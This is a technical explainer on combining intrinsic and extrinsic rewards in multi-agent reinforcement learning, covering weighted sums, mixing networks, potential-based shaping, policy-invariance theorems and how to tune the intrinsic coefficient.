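# Combining intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in multi-agent learning: weighted sums and learned non-linear mixing

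## The two reward signals and where they are combined

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to choose actions in the same environment. They commonly control robot teams, drones that provide wireless coverage, or units in a strategy game. A designer specifies the task through the extrinsic reward, r_ex, a number that arrives after each step and is higher when the task is going well. Agents often learn too little from this reward alone, so designers add an intrinsic reward, r_in, which the learning system generates for itself, for instance as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar places.

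The usual way to combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is a weighted sum, which multiplies the intrinsic reward by a fixed coefficient and adds it to the extrinsic one. Other methods adjust the coefficient during training, or replace the sum with a small neural network that learns how to combine the two rewards. The choice affects how fast a team learns, and it can also affect what the team learns to do, because training pushes agents to increase the combined reward even if it no longer reflects the task.

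### Reward, return, policy and critic

At each step an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task), with later rewards discounted. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the expected return of a policy in the standard way:

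J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is an average over chance events, and the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The formula gives the extrinsic return J_ex when applied to extrinsic rewards and the intrinsic return J_in when applied to intrinsic rewards.

Most current methods also train a critic, a network that estimates expected return. A critic may estimate the return from a state, V(s), or the action value, Q(s, a), which is the return from taking action a in that state. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do there on average. The policy update makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A designer can therefore influence the policy by changing either the reward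 itself or the values or advantages computed from it.

### Teams that share one reward

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent sees only part of the world and acts on its own history of observations, while the whole team receives a single joint reward. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) explains the approach that most methods use in this setting. During training, often in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including the true state, the other agents' policies and a joint estimate of value. After training, each agent acts alone on what it can observe. Agents need rewards only during training, so a network that generates or mixes rewards can use information that no single agent will have when it acts.

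Learning in a team is hard even with a good reward. Bista (2026) calculates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. Each agent's best policy also keeps changing, because its teammates are changing their policies at the same time.

The shared reward is often also rare, which makes learning harder. Many tasks give a reward only on success, and if random actions never lead to success, learning cannot start, as Iqbal and Sha (2019) note in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the small maze in *MIR* (2025), a paper on exploration in teams, one agent must unlock a door before the other can reach the exit, and neither learns anything from the task until both happen. A designer could reward intermediate steps, but Iqbal and Sha warn that such dense rewards are difficult to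 specify without steering agents into behaviour that is good locally but poor overall.

The shared reward also doesn't show how much each agent contributed. Bista asks which of three drones deserves the credit when they improve network service together. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study the extreme case, where one outcome at the end of an episode must guide many agents' earlier actions. They observe that learning a denser team reward helps but does not automatically give each agent a useful update.

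### What intrinsic rewards measure

Novelty is the most common basis for an intrinsic reward. In a small environment, the system counts visits and gives a larger bonus for states it has seen less often. In a large one, it can train a network to reproduce the output of another, randomly initialised network and use the error as the bonus, since the error tends to be high in unfamiliar states. When these bonuses are applied to each agent separately, they often produce redundant exploration, a problem that *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) also describes. Iqbal and Sha give the example of a search-and-rescue team whose members all search the same area. One of their remedies gives an agent the minimum of the whole team's novelty scores for what it observes. If a room scores 0.9 for the agent that has just entered and 0.1 for a teammate that has visited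 it often, the agent that has just entered receives 0.1. This rule would work poorly where travelling in a group is safer, so Iqbal and Sha propose several rules and do not present any of them as best for every task.

Other intrinsic rewards target individual contribution. *LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent its own intrinsic reward function, a network trained to raise the team's extrinsic return. Two agents that receive the same team reward can then receive different feedback for the same moment. The designer doesn't supply a formula for contribution; the network should learn to produce whatever feedback helps the team reward. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* combines novelty and individual credit by rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution to the team's joint exploration.

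Another group of rewards, loosely called social motives, concerns an agent's relations with its teammates. The best-known example, due to Jaques and colleagues, rewards actions that have a large effect on what other agents do. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) explains that the method compares a teammate's policy with and without the influence of the agent's action, and uses the size of the difference as a reward. This reward doesn't distinguish helping from hindering, so an agent could also earn it by blocking a doorway its teammates need to use.

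### The weighted sum

The plain way to join the two signals is to give each agent the combined reward

r_total = r_ex + λ r_in

where λ sets the weight of the intrinsic part. In a team, r_ex is the same for everyone, while r_in usually differs from agent to agent, so agents with one common task can end up training on different totals. Yu and colleagues write the sum with weights that add to one, w r_in + (1 − w) r_ex. For w below 1 this is the same recipe. Dividing through by 1 − w gives a coefficient λ = w/(1 − w), and rescaling every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is better. A weight of w = 0.2 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.25.

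The sum can have any number of terms. *Towards Combining Task-Independent and Learned Task-Dependent Intrinsic Rewards* (Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran, 2026) adds three signals with fixed weights in the cooperative card game Hanabi: the extrinsic reward, a learned intrinsic reward and a task-independent one. The learned reward needs some experience of the extrinsic reward before it can reflect which behaviour is useful, and the task-independent bonus is meant to supply that experience early on. The combination beat standard baselines by a statistically significant margin, so a fixed sum can be more than a weak baseline for complex methods.

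The choice of intrinsic reward matters as well as its weight. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (2024) compared several mixtures on three grid-world tasks. Agents with a bonus for purely local novelty solved none of the tasks. Agents with a bonus for novelty across the team, plus a weighted reward for influencing each other's exploration, did best on all three.

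### Hypernetworks and mixing networks

A fixed sum gives a unit of novelty the same weight in every situation. That weight may be right early in a search but is probably wrong in the middle of a battle that the team is about to win. A mixing network is a small neural network that takes several numbers and outputs one. It can combine them non-linearly, so how much one input contributes depends on the others.

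Designers often generate the mixer's weights with a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network, so that the combination can also depend on circumstances. An ordinary network's weights stay the same for every input after training. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) used a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters to produce the 12,544 weights of a layer in an image classifier. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 99.28% for the conventional version. The paper's other design is more relevant to mixing because its hypernetwork produces new weights at every time step, in response to the current input.

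*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) combines the two ideas for teams. Each agent's network estimates action values from that agent's own observations. Hypernetworks read the full state of the environment and generate the weights of a mixing network, which combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into one team value, Q_tot. Training moves Q_tot towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q_tot of the next step. The hypernetworks take the absolute value of the weights they generate, so no weight in the mixer is negative, and raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. Because of this constraint, called monotonicity, the joint action maximises Q_tot when each agent picks its own highest-valued action. The agents can therefore act without the mixer after training.

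A monotonic mixer can represent some team rewards that a sum cannot. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both press a button and nothing otherwise. No sum of one value per agent fits this, because the values for "both" and "neither" would have to add up to the same total as the values for the two mixed cases, but the first total is 10 and the second is 0. A monotonic mixer can fit it, for instance by taking the smaller of the two agents' values. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that such a mixer still cannot perfectly represent tasks where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

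QMIX mixes the agents' action values, not rewards. The reward enters the training target exactly as the environment gave it, so a badly trained mixer shows up as a prediction error. *AIIR-MIX* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a network, inspired by QMIX, that mixes the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards themselves, so the mixer's output becomes part of the target.

### Three places to join the signals

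The two signals can be combined in the reward, before it reaches any critic. In LIIR, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), each agent's policy trains on a proxy reward equal to r_ex + r_in. This approach is simple and fits almost any learning algorithm, but a critic trained on the total alone cannot separate its parts afterwards. For example, a predicted return of 5 may mean that the agents are likely to succeed or that much of a corridor is unexplored.

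The two signals can also be combined one stage later, in the values or advantages. Iqbal and Sha train separate extrinsic and intrinsic critics and add their outputs, Q_ex + β Q_in, with β in the role of λ. If both critics are exact and use the same discount factor, this gives the same result as adding the rewards, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Moving a weighted sum from rewards to values therefore does not by itself prevent the intrinsic reward from distorting the task objective. Separate critics do keep the extrinsic estimate readable throughout training, and they allow the two estimates to be combined by a rule other than addition.

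*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compares the extrinsic advantage with the intrinsic surplus, meaning the intrinsic return beyond an exploration budget. If the extrinsic advantage is smaller, the policy update uses only that; otherwise, it uses only the intrinsic advantage. For example, if an action has an extrinsic advantage of −2 and its intrinsic advantage and surplus are both 5, a weighted sum with β = 1 gives +3 and makes the action more likely. The paper's rule gives −2 and makes the action less likely, regardless of how novel the result is.

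The last option is to keep separate policies and let them share experience or take turns. Iqbal and Sha also train several sets of policies at once, each with a different intrinsic reward alongside the extrinsic one, while a high-level controller learns to select the set that earns the most extrinsic return. In their experiments, this matched or exceeded the best single intrinsic reward, which varied by task, without using more samples. Andres and colleagues describe a stricter separation in earlier work. One central agent explores with the intrinsic bonus, and the agents that will do the task learn from a shared store of experience without any bonus of their own. This improved the task agents' exploration, whereas giving them the bonus directly made their results worse. Sharing experience requires an algorithm that can learn from actions another policy chose, which rules out some popular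 ones.

### What the designers want

Judging any of these methods requires a definition of the designers' intent that an experiment can check. A workable definition ranks policies by extrinsic return alone, so policy A is better than policy B if J_ex(A) is greater than J_ex(B), regardless of their intrinsic returns.

A combined reward can easily rank policies differently from the extrinsic return alone. With a common discount factor, the return from a weighted sum is J_ex + λ J_in. Suppose policy A has an extrinsic return of 10 and an intrinsic return of 2, while policy B, which wanders more, has 8 and 30. At λ = 0.05 the totals are 10.1 and 9.5, so A still ranks higher. At λ = 0.1 they are 10.2 and 11, so training favours B, even though it is worse at the task. This distortion is Son and colleagues' main objection to the weighted sum, and Andres and colleagues also warn that a bad balance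 between the rewards can produce undesired behaviour. Adding an intrinsic reward preserves the ranking for every coefficient only under special conditions.

The extrinsic reward may itself describe the goal imperfectly. Yu and colleagues treat rewards as proxies for what a designer wants. Their example of a hand-made reward, for a simulated walking robot, already combines a term for staying upright, a term for moving forward and a penalty for effort. If the formula is wrong, the agent may score well through behaviour nobody wanted, a failure known as reward hacking. Measuring J_ex cannot reveal this failure, because J_ex is calculated from the same faulty reward. This is a fair argument for keeping r_ex sparse and close to the real goal and putting the guesswork into r_in, since a crude exploration bonus does less damage when it is left out of the score used to judge the final policy.

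## Deciding what the combined reward must leave unchanged

A designer who measures policies by extrinsic return still has to decide how closely the combined reward must agree with it. Full agreement is hard to get, and some disagreements barely reduce that return.

The weakest requirement is that the best policy under the combined reward is also a best policy for the task. In a team, the designer may also want the combined reward to have the same Nash equilibria as the extrinsic reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Agents that learn separately tend to settle at these equilibria because none of them can improve alone. The strictest requirement is that the combined reward ranks all policies exactly as the extrinsic reward does.

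When agents share one reward, the best joint policy is an equilibrium, because an agent that gained by changing its own policy would raise the shared return above its maximum. A combined reward that preserves the equilibria therefore keeps the best joint policy as one that learning can converge to, though the team may still converge to a different one.

### Bonuses that preserve the optimum and the equilibria

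One family of bonuses is safe by construction. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number, and adds

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the environment moves from state s to state s'. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy of a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent that sees the full state.

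In the proof, the shaping terms from successive steps cancel. The first step of an episode adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which removes the γΦ(s₁), and so on through the episode. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

In a maze where Φ is minus the distance to the exit and γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from distance 5 to distance 4 receives a bonus of 1.04. If it then steps back, it receives −0.95. After discounting, the round trip is worth 0.0995, the same as standing still for two steps, so the agent gains nothing extra by going in circles.

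A bonus for approaching the goal with no penalty for retreating lacks this cancellation, so an agent can collect it repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles under a bonus that was not based on a potential. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of reward shaping to this cause. They also show that potential-based bonuses and positive linear scaling are the only changes to the reward guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

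The γ in the bonus must match the γ in the return, and Φ must be zero in every state that ends an episode. If Φ is 5 at one exit and 0 at another, policies that finish at the first exit receive extra reward that nothing cancels.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the result to several agents whose rewards may differ. Each agent i may have its own potential Φᵢ, and the shaped game has the same Nash equilibria as the original. At an equilibrium, shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s) from all of agent i's action values in state s, so an action that was a best response remains one. A designer could give one agent a potential that rises near a locked door and its teammate a potential that rises near the exit, without adding or removing an equilibrium.

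Lu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a bonus without the potential form may change the equilibria in some game, though not necessarily the one at hand. Their proof assumes that players see the state, but the cancellation holds along every trajectory, whatever the agents can observe. A training system that knows the true state can therefore compute a potential-based bonus for agents that don't know it.

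The drawback of this safety is that the bonus has no lasting effect on which actions are worth taking. Lu and colleagues cite Wiewiora's finding that potential-based shaping has the same effect as a particular choice of initial action values in Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action. The potential can therefore speed up or slow down learning, depending on how well it is chosen, but it doesn't change the optimum.

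Most intrinsic rewards don't have this form. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for each unfamiliar room and subtracts nothing when the agent leaves, so a long tour of unfamiliar rooms yields a higher intrinsic return than a short walk to the exit. The reward for influencing teammates has no built-in deduction either.

### Ranking every policy alike

Preserving the optimal policy is enough only if training finds it. Suppose three policies have extrinsic returns of 10, 9 and 0, and combined returns of 10, 1 and 5. The first policy is still optimal, but a team that doesn't find it will prefer the third policy to the second, even though the third has an extrinsic return of 0. For this reason, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a task as an ordering of all policies. Skalse and Abate argue that an algorithm will rarely find the true optimum in complex environments,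 so the reward has to compare imperfect policies correctly.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which reward changes preserve the optimal policies of one known environment. The optimal actions must keep the highest value in each state, but the values of the other actions can change freely as long as they stay lower. This allows far more changes than the rule of Ng and colleagues, which has to work in environments the designer doesn't know.

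Preserving the full ranking of policies requires a much stricter condition. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives this condition for a single agent in a finite environment: two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same. If opening a door leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 2.

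That equivalence depends on the odds of reaching each room. If the first room becomes nine times as likely as the second, the first version averages 3.6 and the second still averages 2. For one agent in a team, the odds may depend on what its teammates do, so a redistribution computed from that agent's actions alone can become harmful as the teammates learn. Computing the averages for the joint action avoids this problem.

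The weighted sum r_ex + λ r_in ranks policies as r_ex does only if λ r_in can be written as the sum of c r_ex with c > −1, a potential-based bonus, and a term that averages to zero over next states. An ordinary novelty bonus can't be written this way, so any positive λ changes the order of some pair of policies.

How soon a particular pair changes places is easy to calculate. Let plan A have an extrinsic return of 10 and an intrinsic return of 2, and let plan B have 4 and 8. Their totals are 10 + 2λ and 4 + 8λ, which are equal at λ = 1. Above that, the sum ranks B higher, although B is less than half as good at the task. For any two plans where A is better at the task and B collects more intrinsic reward, the order changes at

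λ = [J_ex(A) − J_ex(B)] / [J_in(B) − J_in(A)]

A policy with returns of 8 and 30, like the earlier wandering one, overtakes A once the intrinsic weight passes 2/28, or about 0.07. A policy with returns of 9.9 and 3 overtakes A once the weight passes 0.1, but choosing it loses only 0.1 units of extrinsic return. Agreement with the whole extrinsic ranking is therefore a strict standard, which nearly every weighted sum fails for some pair of policies. The amount of extrinsic return lost matters more than whether the rankings differ.

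### What a non-linear mixer can express

A designer might want to maximise extrinsic return and use intrinsic return only to break ties, or to maximise intrinsic return among policies whose extrinsic return is at least 8. Designers rarely want to trade novelty against success at a constant rate. It would be convenient if a flexible enough mixer could turn goals like the first two into a reward.

A single per-step reward can't express either goal above, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy already meets. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate consider objectives that rank policies using only their returns on several reward functions. They prove that if any single per-step reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. No weighted sum produces the right ranking for these two goals, or for maximising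 the worse of the two returns. In that last case, the right action can depend on which return is lagging so far, and a reward based only on the current state and action can't take that into account.

The proof uses discounted visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. The return from any per-step reward is the sum of each count times its reward, so it is linear in the counts, as are J_ex and J_in. If the combined return depends on the counts only through J_ex and J_in, it must be linear in those two. The technical part of the proof shows that the available policies cover enough of the space of counts for this step to hold.

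The theorem allows non-linear mixers, since a mixer's output is itself a per-step reward. But it implies that a mixer either ranks policies as some weighted sum would, or produces a ranking that depends on something besides the two returns.

A mixer that multiplies r_ex and r_in can favor one policy over another even when their extrinsic and intrinsic returns are the same. For example, one policy might earn 1 of each reward on the first step and nothing on the second, while another earns an extrinsic 1 on the first step and an intrinsic 1 on the second. Without discounting, both policies have J_ex = J_in = 1, but the mixer gives the first a total of 1 and the second a total of 0 because only the first earns both rewards on the same step. The designer may want this, for instance if novelty should count for less in the middle of a battle, but it is a new preference about timing that the designer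 should be able to defend.

Skalse and Abate prove their result for one agent that sees the state. A decentralised team has fewer joint policies to choose from, so a mixer might match a non-linear objective on that smaller set, but nothing guarantees it. If a designer wants a non-linear trade-off between returns, Skalse and Abate suggest applying the non-linear function to the estimated returns and following its gradient, which avoids merging the rewards. Son and colleagues' rule for comparing advantages also keeps the two signals separate until after the critics have evaluated them.

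### Why an increasing function of the reward isn't safe

A mixer whose output always rises with r_ex can still change which episode has the higher total reward. Suppose an agent earns 3 on each of two steps in one episode, and 5 and then 0 in another. The first episode has the higher total, 6 against 5. Squaring is an increasing function for non-negative numbers, but squaring each step's reward changes the totals to 18 and 25, so the second episode ranks higher. The square root errs in the other direction. It ranks an episode with rewards of 2 and 2 above the one with 5 and 0, by about 2.8 to 2.2, although the original totals are 4 and 5.

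A curve that steepens favours bursts of reward, and a curve that flattens favours steady reward. Skalse and Abate show that no curved function avoids this problem in general. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike and γ is at least 0.5, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They don't know whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but most practical settings use a γ of 0.9 or more.

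This is also why the monotonicity constraint in QMIX doesn't carry over to reward mixing. In QMIX, the constraint only has to preserve which action value is largest at a single step, and those values already include expected future rewards. The learning algorithm adds up a reward mixer's outputs over many steps, and applying an increasing function to each step's reward can change which total is larger.

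Skalse and Abate note an exception when the environment allows only some trajectories. If the states form a tree, each state can be reached by only one path, so a designer could set the reward in each state to produce any desired function of the return so far. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is usually designed not to need, and the reward would no longer lead to the same behaviour in other environments.

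A more useful exception covers many sparse tasks. Suppose r_ex takes only two values, 0 on an ordinary step and 1 on success. A straight line passes through any two points, so every increasing function f of this reward is affine, meaning a scaling plus a constant:

f(r_ex) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)] r_ex

The factor in brackets is positive, so it can't reverse any comparison. The constant f(0) is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but if lengths vary, it can change which behavior earns the most reward. With f(0) = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, an agent that never finishes collects a discounted total of 5, which may be more than it would get for succeeding. A mixer for such a task should therefore output zero when both of its inputs are zero.

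The exception also covers only functions of r_ex alone. If the mixer also takes r_in as an input, the slope of the line can vary with r_in. Success might add 1 to the combined reward in a familiar room and 3 in an unfamiliar one, which would give agents a reason to pass up an easy success to succeed somewhere new.

### How much a small coefficient can cost

A weighted sum will usually change the ranking somewhere, so it helps to know how bad the result can get. The bound below is a simple derivation from the definitions, not a theorem from the papers above.

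Let π* be the best policy for the task and π_λ the best policy for the sum. Because π_λ is best for the sum,

J_ex(π_λ) + λ J_in(π_λ) ≥ J_ex(π*) + λ J_in(π*)

Moving the terms around gives

J_ex(π*) − J_ex(π_λ) ≤ λ [J_in(π_λ) − J_in(π*)]

The left side is the extrinsic return lost by training on the sum. The right side is at most λ times the range of J_in, the difference between the highest and lowest intrinsic returns any policy can have.

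If r_in stays between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, then J_in lies between −100 and 100, a range of 200. With λ = 0.01, the optimal policy for the sum loses at most 2 units of extrinsic return. A bonus between 0 and 1 halves both the range and the maximum loss. So a designer who can accept a loss of L can use any λ up to L divided by the range, without knowing anything else about the task.

A loss of 2 units hardly matters if good policies earn 200. But if the only extrinsic reward is a single 1 for success, 2 is more than the highest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing. λ would have to be below 0.005 to bring the bound below 1.

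The bound is often pessimistic because it allows for a policy that collects the maximum bonus on every step, but novelty usually runs out. Still, no tighter bound of this kind exists. With plans A and B above and λ just over 1, B maximizes the sum, the loss is 6, and the bound is just over 6.

The same reasoning covers learned mixers. If a mixer's output never differs from r_ex by more than δ on any step, the policy that is optimal for that output loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) in extrinsic return. In both cases, the bound applies to the optimal policy, so if training ends short of the best combined return, that shortfall adds to the possible loss. The bound also assumes a fixed r_in, so a bonus that changes during training needs a separate analysis.

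### The bound for a team

Each agent in a team usually has its own intrinsic reward, so no single policy is best for all of them and the argument has to start from an equilibrium. Suppose the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium of the new game, in which agent i trains on r_ex + λ r_in,i. Agent i can't raise its combined return by changing only its own policy. If such a change raises the team's extrinsic return, it must lower λ J_in,i by at least as much, so the extrinsic gain is at most λ times the range of agent i's intrinsic return.

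The new equilibrium is thus an approximate equilibrium of the team game. Another elementary derivation shows that no agent acting alone could improve the team's extrinsic return by more than the same bound, which is 2 units with the numbers above. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for a single agent, because it limits only what each agent could add by itself.

Small losses from private intrinsic rewards can add up across agents. Suppose each of ten agents adds 1 to the team's return by doing its share of the work, but can instead wander off and collect intrinsic reward worth 1.5 after multiplication by λ. Every agent wanders off, since it gives up 1 and gains 1.5. The team loses 10, although any one agent could recover only 1 by going back to work, which is within the bound of 1.5. If all ten agents shared one intrinsic reward with the same range, the best joint policy for the sum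 of extrinsic and weighted intrinsic reward could lose at most 1.5 of the team's return.

A team can also get stuck when there are no intrinsic rewards. In the earlier button example, where two agents earn 10 only if both press, neither gains by pressing alone, so doing nothing is an exact equilibrium as well as the worst possible outcome. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, warn that when a game has several equilibria, even agents whose interests don't conflict may fail to learn the best way to coordinate. The problem gets worse when they don't know the game in advance and each receives noisy rewards.

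So a designer may not want to preserve every equilibrium. A small private bonus for trying the button would make pressing worthwhile even for an agent acting alone. Doing nothing would no longer be an equilibrium, so both agents would press and discover the reward of 10. Potential-based shaping can't remove the bad equilibrium because it preserves all of them. It may change which one the team finds, but it doesn't guarantee that the team will find the better one.

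### When a different optimum helps

The button example illustrates a broader argument against strict invariance. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced what became the optimal reward framework. It starts with an agent that has a particular learning method and limitations, a set of environments, and a score that measures what the designer cares about. The optimal reward is the one that produces the highest expected score when this agent learns from it. Since the score itself is one of the candidate rewards, the optimal reward can't do worse than the score and may do better.

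Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea with a simulated animal in a 6 × 6 grid containing two boxes, and scored it by how much food it ate. To eat, the animal had to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded opening boxes as well as eating, so the animal learned to reach and open the boxes while they were empty and was ready when food appeared. Over its life, it ate more than an animal with the best reward function that rewarded only eating.

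The search also found reward functions under which the animal kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat. This is the distortion that the invariance theorems rule out. The search rejected those rewards only because it judged every candidate by how much food the animal ate.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how the benefit depends on the agent's limitations. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. The bird planned far ahead, but its model of the world couldn't keep track of where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.0060 it would have eaten by moving at random. Adding a reward for actions it hadn't taken recently raised its intake to 0.0745. An agent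 that kept track of the places it had searched reached 0.1153.

The best weights in that experiment were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the exploration term, equivalent to a λ of about 6.7. The bound above would have ruled out so large a coefficient. Exploration also remained useful permanently because worms kept reappearing in unknown places, and Sorg and colleagues point out that it can be best for such limited agents to keep exploring. Fading out the bonus towards the end of training would therefore have made the bird perform worse.

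In another of their experiments, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate depths, sometimes as much as planning two more steps. It gave no benefit at a depth of eight or more, which was enough to reach any worm in this world. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limitations does not benefit from a reward other than the designer's own.

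These results are consistent with the invariance theorems, which describe what a perfect optimiser would do with a reward. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) separates two roles of a reward, evaluating policies and guiding the agent's behaviour. Guidance rewards are used because real agents aren't perfect optimisers, and agents in a team are further limited because none of them knows exactly how the others will act. In the paper, each of two agents adjusted its own guidance reward from experience, while the shared team reward remained the measure of success. In two simple domains, these teams did better than teams that planned directly with the shared reward. Individual guidance rewards also led to better specialisation than a shared reward did, whether the shared reward was learned or given.

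That comparison included the computing time spent finding the rewards. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use the term weak mitigation when a better reward merely exists, and strong mitigation when an agent still benefits after spending part of its limited computing time searching for one. Liu and colleagues found strong mitigation in teams of two agents that had a perfect model of how the environment works. The evidence is thinner for larger teams that must learn everything from experience.

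I think the optimal reward framework gives good reason to break invariance, as long as the designer keeps measuring extrinsic return and treats the reward as fitted to one learner. A coefficient that helps a weak learner may be too large for a stronger one, so a designer who improves the algorithm or trains for longer has reason to retune it.

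## Choosing and tuning a fixed coefficient

The effect of a given λ depends on the size of both rewards. A coefficient of 0.01 is small if the intrinsic reward stays below 1 and a success earns 200, but large if the intrinsic reward is in the thousands. The designer therefore measures both rewards first, then picks a starting value, trains with several values around it, and keeps the one whose policies earn the most extrinsic return.

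Choosing a fixed coefficient takes some care. In single-agent experiments, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, found that large intrinsic rewards disrupted training, small ones had no useful effect on exploration, and the values that worked depended on the size of the task's rewards.

### Putting both signals on a known scale

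A short pilot run is enough to measure the signals, as long as the designer logs r_ex and r_in separately. Many designers then normalise each signal by dividing it by its standard deviation σ, so that both have a similar spread. The agents now train on r_ex/σ_ex + λ r_in/σ_in. Multiplying this by σ_ex doesn't change which policy is better, and it shows the coefficient that the original rewards are really getting:

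λ_effective = λ σ_ex / σ_in

In the first section's example, policy A had the higher weighted sum at λ = 0.05, but the wandering policy B had the higher sum at λ = 0.1. Suppose a designer sets λ = 0.05, and a colleague then divides only the intrinsic reward by its standard deviation of 0.5. The configuration file still lists λ = 0.05, but the effective coefficient is now 0.1, so training favours B.

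Many systems update σ, the standard deviation they divide rewards by, throughout training, so the effective coefficient drifts. A novelty bonus normally shrinks as agents run out of unfamiliar places. If its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a running normaliser scales the bonus up by ten times as much as before, which cancels the decline. Normalising a sparse extrinsic reward causes a different drift. A reward of 1 that arrives once in 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so each success counts as about 100 after division. Once the team succeeds every 100 steps, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and a success counts as only about 10. The intrinsic reward therefore has ten times as much weight relative to a success once the team has learned the task.

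It is safer to estimate both scales once, from the pilot run, and then freeze them. Subtracting the mean is also risky when episodes vary in length, because it adds a constant to every step's reward.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses two different reward scales. For simulated robots, λ was 1 and the extrinsic reward was multiplied by 0.01, which is equivalent to λ = 100 on the original rewards. For Atari games, the paper clipped each extrinsic reward to between −1 and 1, kept the intrinsic reward in the same range, and tried values of λ from 0.003 to 0.05. Anyone who copies a coefficient from the paper has to copy the scaling too. Clipping can also change the ranking of policies before any intrinsic reward is added, because rewards of 1 and 100 both become 1.

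### From a starting value to a sweep

A reasonable first value makes the intrinsic part a chosen fraction ρ of the extrinsic return:

λ = ρ × (extrinsic return of a good episode) / (range of intrinsic returns)

Suppose a good episode earns an extrinsic return of 20 and intrinsic returns range from 0 to 400. With ρ = 0.1, the coefficient's starting value is 0.1 × 20/400 = 0.005. If every policy in the pilot run instead collected an intrinsic return between 380 and 420, only 40 units depended on behaviour, and the starting value would be 0.1 × 20/40 = 0.05. In a sparse task where the pilot run never succeeds, the designer can use the extrinsic return that a success would bring.

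Because this choice makes λ times the intrinsic range equal to ρ times 20, the earlier bound on lost return implies that the optimal policy for a single agent or a fully shared reward loses at most a fraction ρ of a good episode's return. This guarantee depends on measuring the range accurately, and a few pilot policies rarely reach the ends of the true range.

A sweep over the fixed coefficient λ should cover values that differ by a roughly constant factor, for example 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.005, 0.015 and 0.05, plus zero. Comparing the other runs with λ = 0 shows whether the intrinsic reward helps. If the best value lies at the edge of the grid, the designer should extend the grid.

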